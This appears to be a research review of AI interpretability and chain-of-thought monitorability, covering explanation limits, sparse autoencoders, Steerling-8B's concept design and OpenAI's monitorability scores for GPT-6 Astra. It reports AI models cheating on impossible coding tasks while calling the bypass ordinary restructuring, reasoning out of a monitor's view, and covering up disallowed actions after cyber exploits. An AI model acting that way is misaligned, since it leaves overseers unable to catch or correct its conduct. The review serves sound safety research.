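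The same methods become informative once the user knows a limit on the model's complexity. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.4 and rises by 0.1 per extra €1,000 of income, and that this slope changes by at most 0.02 with each extra €1,000. With €2,000 more, the applicant would score between 0.56 and 0.64. Without that limit, the score could be anything. A lender that gives applicants this kind of explanation would also have to tell them the limit.

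*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about methods that divide a prediction among the inputs, including the widely used SHAP. For a model with one input, SHAP's figure is the output for this case minus the average output. Suppose two lending models use only income, and both give an applicant a score of 0.6 when their average score is 0.5. SHAP reports 0.1 for income in both, even if a higher income would raise the score in one and lower it in the other.

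Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any model class about as flexible as neural networks, a user who has only the SHAP figures cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output. This result describes the worst case, so they also trained networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP was close to random guessing there too. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on the simpler tabular data. The researchers propose defining the question precisely, then changing the input and running the model many times. This can answer an applicant's question without a short description of the model.

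### The "regulatory impossibility" theorem

Rao concludes from this framework that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The proof assumes that people can understand only explanations up to some fixed length, that unrestricted capability allows K(f) to grow without limit, and that an explanation must approximate the whole model. It also requires the error to become significant as the model's complexity grows past that fixed length.

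Rao does not establish this last step. The proof relies on a lower limit equal to the smallest possible change in a single output. If a model's outputs are whole percentages, that limit is one percentage point, whether the model is slightly more complex than the explanation or a billion times more complex.

A short explanation of a complex model can have a small average error. Suppose a model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, giving about a billion possible cases, and follows one short rule in all but a million of them, scattered at random. Specifying the exceptions takes about 12 million bits, roughly fifty times as much information as the record for memorising digits of pi. Yet the short rule matches the model in 99.9% of cases. Adding more inputs, with exceptions at the same rate, can make the model arbitrarily complex without increasing the rule's average error.

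The theorem is easier to defend if "error" means the largest error on any input. By that measure, a summary that gives a "yes" instead of a "no" on even one input has the maximum possible error. Whether this is the right measure depends on which inputs the summary gets wrong. A bank might accept a summary of its lending model that is wrong about one applicant in a thousand. But a summary is useless to a safety regulator if it omits the few requests for which a model gives instructions for making a weapon.

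The theorem still implies that a law cannot demand explanations that are both readable and exact for every possible model. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, because it requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, and the system must also stay accurate. But users can interpret an output without an exact account of the model on every input, so the theorem does not show a contradiction.

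### Capability, program length and understanding

The assumption that more capable models have a larger K is also doubtful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games such as chess and Go, learned only from the rules and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. If rerunning the training code with the same random numbers produces the same network, K for that network is at most about the length of the code. AlphaZero became far better at chess during training, while this limit grew only by the few bits needed to record how long the training ran. The code would also count as an exact explanation in Rao's sense, although reading it would not explain why AlphaZero chose a particular move.

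Suzuki and Wang try to connect explanation length to performance directly. They measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. If that program is long and the model gives the right answer a high probability, any explanation that lets a reader calculate the model's probabilities exactly must also be long. This holds even for an explanation of a single answer.

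But a program can always produce an answer by storing it, so the minimum explanation length that Suzuki and Wang derive is never much greater than the length of the answer. For a yes-or-no lending decision it is almost nothing, and for a page of text it is about a page, which anyone could read. Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That is sensible advice for large models, but their size is a better reason for it than the theorem is.

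Short programs can also be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny neural networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. At Suzuki and Wang's reading speed, a person could read its parameters in about two minutes. Researchers worked out what several of its internal units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but they could not derive the network's accuracy from its structure, which is part of what ARC means by understanding it. They understood the task itself well enough to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Rao's open problems include finding measures of complexity that better match human thinking.

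ARC's own research aims at explanations for algorithms to use rather than for people to read. *Competing with sampling* proposes formal explanations, which may be as large as the network, that an algorithm would use to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testing the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect the risk. An algorithm that knew about the three failures could estimate each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total. The complexity gap theorem does not rule this out, because the explanation need not be simpler than the model. Such an explanation could give an auditor a reliable estimate of the risk, but it would not help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision.

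## Do the internals of language models become harder to understand as the models grow?

Larger language models contain more to explain, so a complete account of how one works is probably becoming even harder to produce. The individual parts of a larger model are not clearly harder to understand, and some researchers think they are easier.

Most researchers start with a finished model and try to work out what happens inside it. The alternative is to build a model with a readable step in its computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model with 8 billion parameters. Earlier language models built this way were much smaller. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which is building a business on such models.

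### Taking a finished model apart

As a language model processes text, each of its units, or neurons, outputs a number called its activation. The obvious way to understand a neuron is to look at which texts activate it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when the company tried this, it worked for some neurons, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

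The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, if the concepts rarely occur together. Each neuron then helps represent more than one concept, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that learns from the activations of a finished model without changing the model. It approximates a list of activations h as

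h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each a is how active that feature is at this point in the text. There can be millions of features, but researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild h accurately while using only a few at a time. People or another AI system then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found one that corresponds to "genres of music that express discontent".

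Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a name alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can check this chain by suppressing "Texas" and seeing whether the model still answers "Austin".

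### How much of a model these methods explain

Anthropic found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that finding every feature with the same method would take far more computation than training the model did.

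*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that circuit tracing gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and even a successful trace covered only part of the model's computation.

Larger autoencoders find more features, and more specific ones, but larger models also contain more features. Amodei notes that Anthropic's most capable models are more complicated than the one in which it found 30 million features. The same number would presumably be a smaller share of the features in those models.

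The features may also not be the units in which a model computes. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that autoencoders with different random starting points produce different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs offers an alternative to this method and so has an interest in its weaknesses, but other researchers produced these results.

### Whether neurons become easier to read

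In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people to interpret individual units in a range of image-recognition models. Their paper, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reports that neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers an explanation that fits this result. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no readable neurons, which helped persuade researchers that superposition was common. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After he made standard improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, a model's design affects how interpretable it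 is more than its size does.

Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. This contradicts the more common view that superposition is an expected result of training densely connected networks, a view also found in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026). Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

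Even if he is right about neurons, a list of readable parts doesn't explain the whole, as ARC found with its 432-parameter network. A model with a trillion parameters might have readable neurons but too many connections between them for anyone to follow.

### Amodei's race, and where it stands

Amodei's essay describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Developers do not design a model's internal workings directly, so they cannot rule out that it has learned to deceive people. Testing its behaviour is unreliable, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Developers therefore need to examine the model's internals, and Amodei worried that they would learn how to do this too late. He would bet on them having a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses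 in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic nevertheless set itself an earlier deadline, aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is a few weeks away, and Anthropic does not seem to have met the goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He writes that the team urgently needs to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative.

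Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams have thus stopped making a full account of a large model their main aim, though neither change proves that such an account is impossible.

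Researchers have made progress on the narrower aim of detecting particular facts about commercial models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention one.

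Training does not directly reward these descriptions for being faithful, or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An auditor can use such a tool to find a lead and then test it, without understanding the rest of the model. Anthropic's researchers are also improving tools that read concepts from a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from one that more reliably detects intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

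Lindsey adds that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. His team now helps investigate what the model was "thinking" during these incidents. For accountability, such investigations may matter more than a complete understanding of the model, since people who want an explanation usually want it for one incident.

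### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies, then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. A model that grades arthritis from X-rays might estimate the size of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, then calculate the grade as a weighted sum of the two. A doctor can read the estimates and correct one that is wrong.

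No fixed list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to write a sentence. Madsen and colleagues therefore split the activations at the end of the network into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The term k is the sum of the contributions of the known concepts, which are named before training starts. The term u covers the unknown concepts, which the model forms during training, and r is the remainder. The last step, which scores every possible next word, is linear, so each score splits in the same way. If the word "goal" scores 5, for example, known concepts might contribute 2.5 (including 1.2 from "football"), unknown concepts 2 and the remainder 0.5. These amounts add up exactly to the score, whereas a method such as LIME only approximates the model.

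To get the names, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages. Guide Labs then grouped the tags, about 500 million of them, into 33,732 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training data, 1.5 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in all. Each label applies to a whole passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.

Training then pursues four goals at once. The model has to

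- predict the text
- recognise the labelled concepts
- use the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss
- keep the two kinds of concept from carrying the same information.

The finished model, Steerling-8B, also differs from most language models because it learns by filling in hidden words rather than always predicting the next one. This gives it a learned way to represent a missing word, which helps in estimating how much each word of a prompt mattered.

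The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) described this as tracing the output to the training data that drove it. Madsen and colleagues are more careful, saying that the method finds similar passages but does not show which ones caused the output.

### Whether the cost stays fixed

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concepts reduce performance by training small language models with and without them. They trained two kinds of model, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in hidden words, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. They conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

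Their figures support the claim that the penalty did not grow. With each tenfold increase in computation, the best achievable prediction error fell by about 13% for the ordinary next-word models and about 15% for the versions with concepts. For the models that fill in words, the figures were 11% and 15%. The gap therefore narrowed, so "fixed" is a loose description.

If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the smallest models distort the trend. The concept library is the same size for every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look unusually fast. The experiment is good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty in the range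 tested, but weaker evidence of how large the penalty is for a big model.

Steerling-8B did slightly worse than the researchers had predicted from the small models. Its error was 2.72 rather than 2.61, which means that it gave the correct words roughly 10% less probability than predicted. The researchers compared it with other organisations' models, each of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Measuring directly how much the interpretable design reduces performance at this size would require comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

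Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six other models averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower, close to the "within 10%" that Guide Labs reports. But the 57.8% average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beat, Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). The best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%.

The gap widened after the developers trained the models to follow instructions, as they do for chatbots. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 45.4% for five comparable models, and DeepSeek 7B overtook it. Some of this shortfall surely comes from using less computation, and Guide Labs also did only basic instruction training. It is unclear from the results how much is due to the concepts.

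### Whether the model became more interpretable

Guide Labs used four measures of interpretability that it designed itself. All four improved with more computation in both kinds of small model. The table gives the results for Steerling-8B at the end of each stage of training.

| Measure | Better when | First stage | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
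| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the output score from all concepts | higher | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Match between concept names and the words they favour (1–5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Even a poor detector would have a low detection error, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten were present, a detector that gave every concept the same tiny probability, regardless of the text, would have an error of only 0.0027. The February announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

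The overlap between the model's known and unknown concepts got much worse during instruction training, which produces the version that people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a dialogue, where a question and its answer can involve quite different ones.

The share of the score that comes from concepts includes both known and unknown ones. Steerling-8B has about three unknown concepts for each known one. Since the second stage of training, it has used at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each point in the text, so up to four fifths of the concepts behind a word may be ones that nobody defined in advance. Training also pushes the unknown concepts to capture whatever the known ones leave out. A share of 89% therefore shows that little of the score comes from outside the concepts, but not that most of it comes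 from the known ones.

Guide Labs names the unknown concepts afterwards, much as other researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder. In its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, most known concepts scored 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of coherence and most unknown ones scored 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

One of the tests used human annotators, and it evaluated the concept library, not the model. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept and that 17% were incoherent. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, annotators rated Guide Labs' names slightly above names written by other people. The names are therefore mostly reasonable. The study did not test whether someone who reads Steerling-8B's explanations can predict its behaviour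 or spot its mistakes.

### What the breakdown leaves unexplained

A concept's name can be reasonable but still mislead a reader. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The breakdown would correctly show how much that concept added to the score, but a reader would not learn that gender had played a part. The researchers call this leakage and try to reduce it by giving the model the correct labels for much of its training.

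simulus, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection in response to the February announcement. Training a model to produce the right concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. This is partly wrong, because the contributions feed directly into the output. Leakage is the part of the objection that survives, since the contributions may carry something other than what their names suggest.

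Guide Labs' attempts to steer the model are some evidence on this point, because adding more of a concept should produce text about it if the concept does what its name says. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength, a failure the researchers link to rarer concepts. They then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. When asked for the concept in the prompt instead, the earlier version had scored 0.91 for expressing it and 1.59 for quality, so steering brought out the concept more strongly but produced worse text.

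The library also limits what people can learn from the breakdown. Almost all of its concepts are topics, 38% of them in science, and only eight of the 33,732 relate to alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Someone could learn that an answer drew on Mediterranean cuisine, but would find it harder to tell that the answer was meant to mislead. Madsen and colleagues hope that future libraries will be larger and that users will be able to add to them.

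Also, people can read only the end of the computation. An ordinary deep network still processes the prompt and determines which concepts activate, as in Rudin's example of the network that identifies birds. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. In a frontier model, the concept parameters would be less than 1% of the total, so they would add little overhead, but nearly all the growth would be in the part people cannot read.

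Nobody has yet tried this at the frontier. Meta used about 500 times as much computation to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 as Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs also has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because it offers an invitation-only platform built on the model (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

No independent group appears to have repeated the scaling experiments, but Guide Labs has released the model's parameters, so outsiders can check some of its claims without training a model. A useful test would be to switch off the unknown concepts and the remainder, then measure how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

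## Does a language model's written reasoning stay informative as models improve?

Most of the strongest language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text without special tools. It is still informative on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the steps, but newer models can solve harder problems without doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards, reports that readers can learn substantially less from its written reasoning than from that of earlier models.

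### Three properties of written reasoning

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. If it writes down an intermediate result in its chain of thought, it can read the result back and continue from there, which lets it carry out longer calculations.

People used to get a chain of thought by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train models to produce one through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that this favours reasoning that helps the model reach its answer.

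Suppose a maths question comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes a page of algebra and answers B. Someone checking the model could ask

- whether the answer depends on the written steps, so that changing a line of the algebra would change the answer
- whether the text names what influenced the answer, such as the professor's note
- how accurately a reader can tell from the text whether the model used the note.

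The last of these is monitorability. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model because there is too much text for people to check.

The other two are aspects of faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the computation behind the output. Readers often don't need complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out a step, but anyone who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning.

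### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

Oliver Bentham and colleagues repeated this work on three families of models in 2024 and questioned what it measured. A small model may favour one answer choice, such as A, whatever the question. Its answer then stays the same when someone changes the reasoning, or it may change for reasons that have little to do with the reasoning. Once Bentham and colleagues corrected for such preferences, small models looked far less unfaithful, and the corrected measure closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74). The test may therefore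 have measured how well the models could answer the questions.

Both studies used ordinary questions, and nobody knows what steps a model really takes to answer them. Xin designed a task in which every step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing out the contents of all four boxes after each one. If the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the model should write B A C D. Xin replaces one such line with a false but possible arrangement, say D A C B, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that works from the text will write D C A B, while one that ignores the false line will write the correct arrangement, B C A D.

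Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 problems each. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the false line 16% to 18% of the time in models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time in models with 14 billion. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern. Even the capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps when they had to answer without writing any steps.

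The rise is weaker evidence of growing dependence than it first appears. A model that ignored the false line would return to the correct arrangement, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 models mostly produced some other wrong arrangement, probably because they were bad at swapping. Xin tries to allow for this by counting only problems the model had got right up to the edited line, and dependence still increases with size. But a small model can get the first few swaps right and then make a mistake in a later one. The experiment does show that capable models with up to 14 billion parameters work from what they have written when they cannot do the task otherwise.

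Xin's study covers one artificial task and none of the largest models, and it ran the Qwen3 models with their longer "thinking" mode switched off. Its easiest problems, which had only two swaps, hint at what may happen in larger models. Without writing any steps, the smallest Qwen3 model with post-training (the further training that follows learning from text) solved 9% of them, and the largest solved 58%. Xin expects models to depend less on the text once they can do the work internally. Lanham's finding and Xin's can therefore both be right, because one model may need to write out steps for a task that another can do without them.

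In 2026, Ashwath Vaithinathan Aravindan and Mayank Kejriwal inserted errors into mathematical reasoning and found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones, which also seems to conflict with Xin's result. But an arithmetic error usually contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a good model can recalculate. To detect Xin's false line, a model would have to redo every earlier swap.

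### Whether the text names what influenced the answer

A model's answer can depend on every step of its written reasoning and also on a fact that the reasoning does not include. For example, a model that screens loan applications might base its decision partly on its written analysis of an applicant's income and debts, and partly on the applicant's name, which the analysis never mentions.

Xin cites two demonstrations of this kind of omission. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the written reasoning did not mention, and Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in 2025. Model size seems to matter little. When Richard Young tested twelve open reasoning models in 2026, training method and model family were better predictors than parameter count of whether a model acknowledged a hint. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts also found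 that larger models were no more faithful unless trained to be.

So larger models can rely on their written steps more consistently without being any more likely to disclose outside influences. Neither result alone determines how well a monitor will work, because that also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, the prompt is changed, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must determine whether the model's output has a particular property, such as cheating on a programming task.

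The score, called g-mean², is

true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the runs in which the model cheated and clears 95% of the others. Its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Tossing a coin would score 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0, because it would catch all the cheating but clear none of the other runs.

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when its score is good. If the model cheats in one run out of 1,000, then over 10,000 runs the monitor above would flag about 500 honest runs and 8 in which the model cheated. Only about one flag in 63 would be right, and someone would have to check the rest.

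Hints make scoring harder because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If a model gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 30 of those 50 percentage points. That is at least 60% of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor is therefore scored on whether it detects the hint often enough across many runs of the same question.

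### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and became more so when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily.

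OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its own large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent decline late in one run to noise in a single test, which required the monitor to recognise when a model was deliberately giving wrong answers. By that stage of the run, the model had almost stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the score counted ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones that the monitor had missed.

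To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models. The largest used about a hundred times as much computation as the smallest in its initial training on text. OpenAI then trained all of them with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This makes sense because a larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can work out more without writing it down.

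A company that planned to run a large model at low effort could therefore run a smaller model for longer instead. It would pay for more computation and might lose a little capability, and OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax. Users might also wait longer for an answer, which OpenAI did not account for. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. It is also unclear what a company should do if it needs everything its largest model can do at full effort, since no smaller model could replace it.

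MonitorBench, a set of tests that Han Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, gives a less encouraging result. According to Xin, they found that more capable models tended to be less monitorable. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding on length, because a model may become easier to monitor when it reasons for longer and still be harder to monitor than a weaker model. Wang and colleagues also found that monitorability was higher when the decisive facts shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer, which agrees with Xin's results on tasks that a model has to work through in writing.

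Follow-up questions can add to what a model's original chain of thought reveals about its actions. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while they still had access to their original reasoning. Monitors did better when they could read the models' new reasoning, and improved less when they saw only the new answers. Such questions could help an investigator after an incident, though OpenAI tried only a few kinds and calls the results preliminary.

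### Which test items count

Part of the difference between two models' scores can come from the test questions. For tests with hints, Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. This split prevents the same chance result from both qualifying a question and inflating its score.

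The threshold is high. If the hinted answer appears in 4 of the 18 runs without the hint, it must appear in at least 10 of the 18 runs with it. An increase of 28 percentage points, from 4 runs to 9, would not qualify. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well a monitor detects weak influences, which could still affect many people if a company used the model for thousands of decisions.

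Different hints also work on different models, so two models that take the same test may be scored on different questions. Researchers use different cut-offs too. OpenAI withholds a result if fewer than 10% of the questions show a detectable effect, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks the same score during reinforcement learning, sets its threshold at 5%. These differences make it risky to compare scores across papers.

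Tests of whether a monitor can detect cheating depend on correct labels. Some coding tasks require a program so short or so fast that no honest solution should pass, so the test labels every passing solution as cheating. But a strong model may find a valid program that the designers thought impossible, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating would then be marked wrong. More capable models are more likely to find such programs, so these errors could make them look less monitorable than they are.

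OpenAI reports a similar problem with a test of whether a model gets the user's consent before it acts. Most of the monitor's apparent misses on long reasoning came from disagreements with the grader that supplies the labels, such as over which file operation needed consent.

Even with perfect labels, an average over all the tests would combine results that measure different things. The tests with hints mainly measure how well a model's reasoning reports what influenced it. A regulator who wants to know whether monitoring would catch serious misconduct would learn more from the tests of harmful actions alone.

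### GPT-6 Astra

Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI will report monitorability in the system cards of its frontier reasoning models as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. They also added results to the cards of older models, so outsiders can follow the trend over several generations.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its card compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. Averaged over the tests, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The monitor also did worse with Astra than with Sol when it saw everything the model produced.

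Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and it often left out the evidence the monitor needed. On three of the tests, the gap between the two models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

Comparing reasoning of equal length helps find the cause, but it makes the change look smaller than it would be in practice, because a monitor has to work with whatever a model writes. When OpenAI set both models to medium effort, Astra wrote much less and scored lower on almost every test.

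On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. One of them, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", checks whether information added to a health question changes the answer. The added information changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the information more often than Sol's did. Someone who read only the reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the answer acknowledged.

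In the coding tasks with impossible requirements, Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. Astra's wording makes the text more ambiguous, though OpenAI does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only actions and final outputs. Some of this was a real improvement, as with the health answers, but OpenAI attributes part of it to monitors misjudging Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety and security restrictions more often than Sol, but this does not show whether anyone could tell when Astra violates them.

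### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this with competition maths. It estimated how long humans take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. The Astra card gives 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

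Xin suggested watching for this kind of change. A problem that would take a person half an hour has many intermediate steps, and a reader would see none of them. AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra's training data included some of the problems. AISI did not test whether monitoring works on Astra overall.

Safety researchers argued over the result, and some said that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

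In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

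The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a more pessimistic view of reinforcement learning than OpenAI took in its 2025 study, which measured monitorability directly but in only two training runs. Unlike its predecessors, Astra gained markedly more control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

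Some designs allow more computation between words. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two small looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four, six and eight loops. In stress tests that encouraged the models to conceal information, extra loops made the chain of thought less informative on logic, science and engineering tasks, but had little effect on the other five.

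Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse overall, and looping affected them erratically. On a task about legal judgments, where the models were not encouraged to conceal anything, the score fell from 93% to 32% for the smaller model and rose from 96% to 99% for the larger one as the loops increased from four to eight. These results do not show that looping always harms monitoring, and the models are far smaller than any frontier model.

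### Whether people can still read the text

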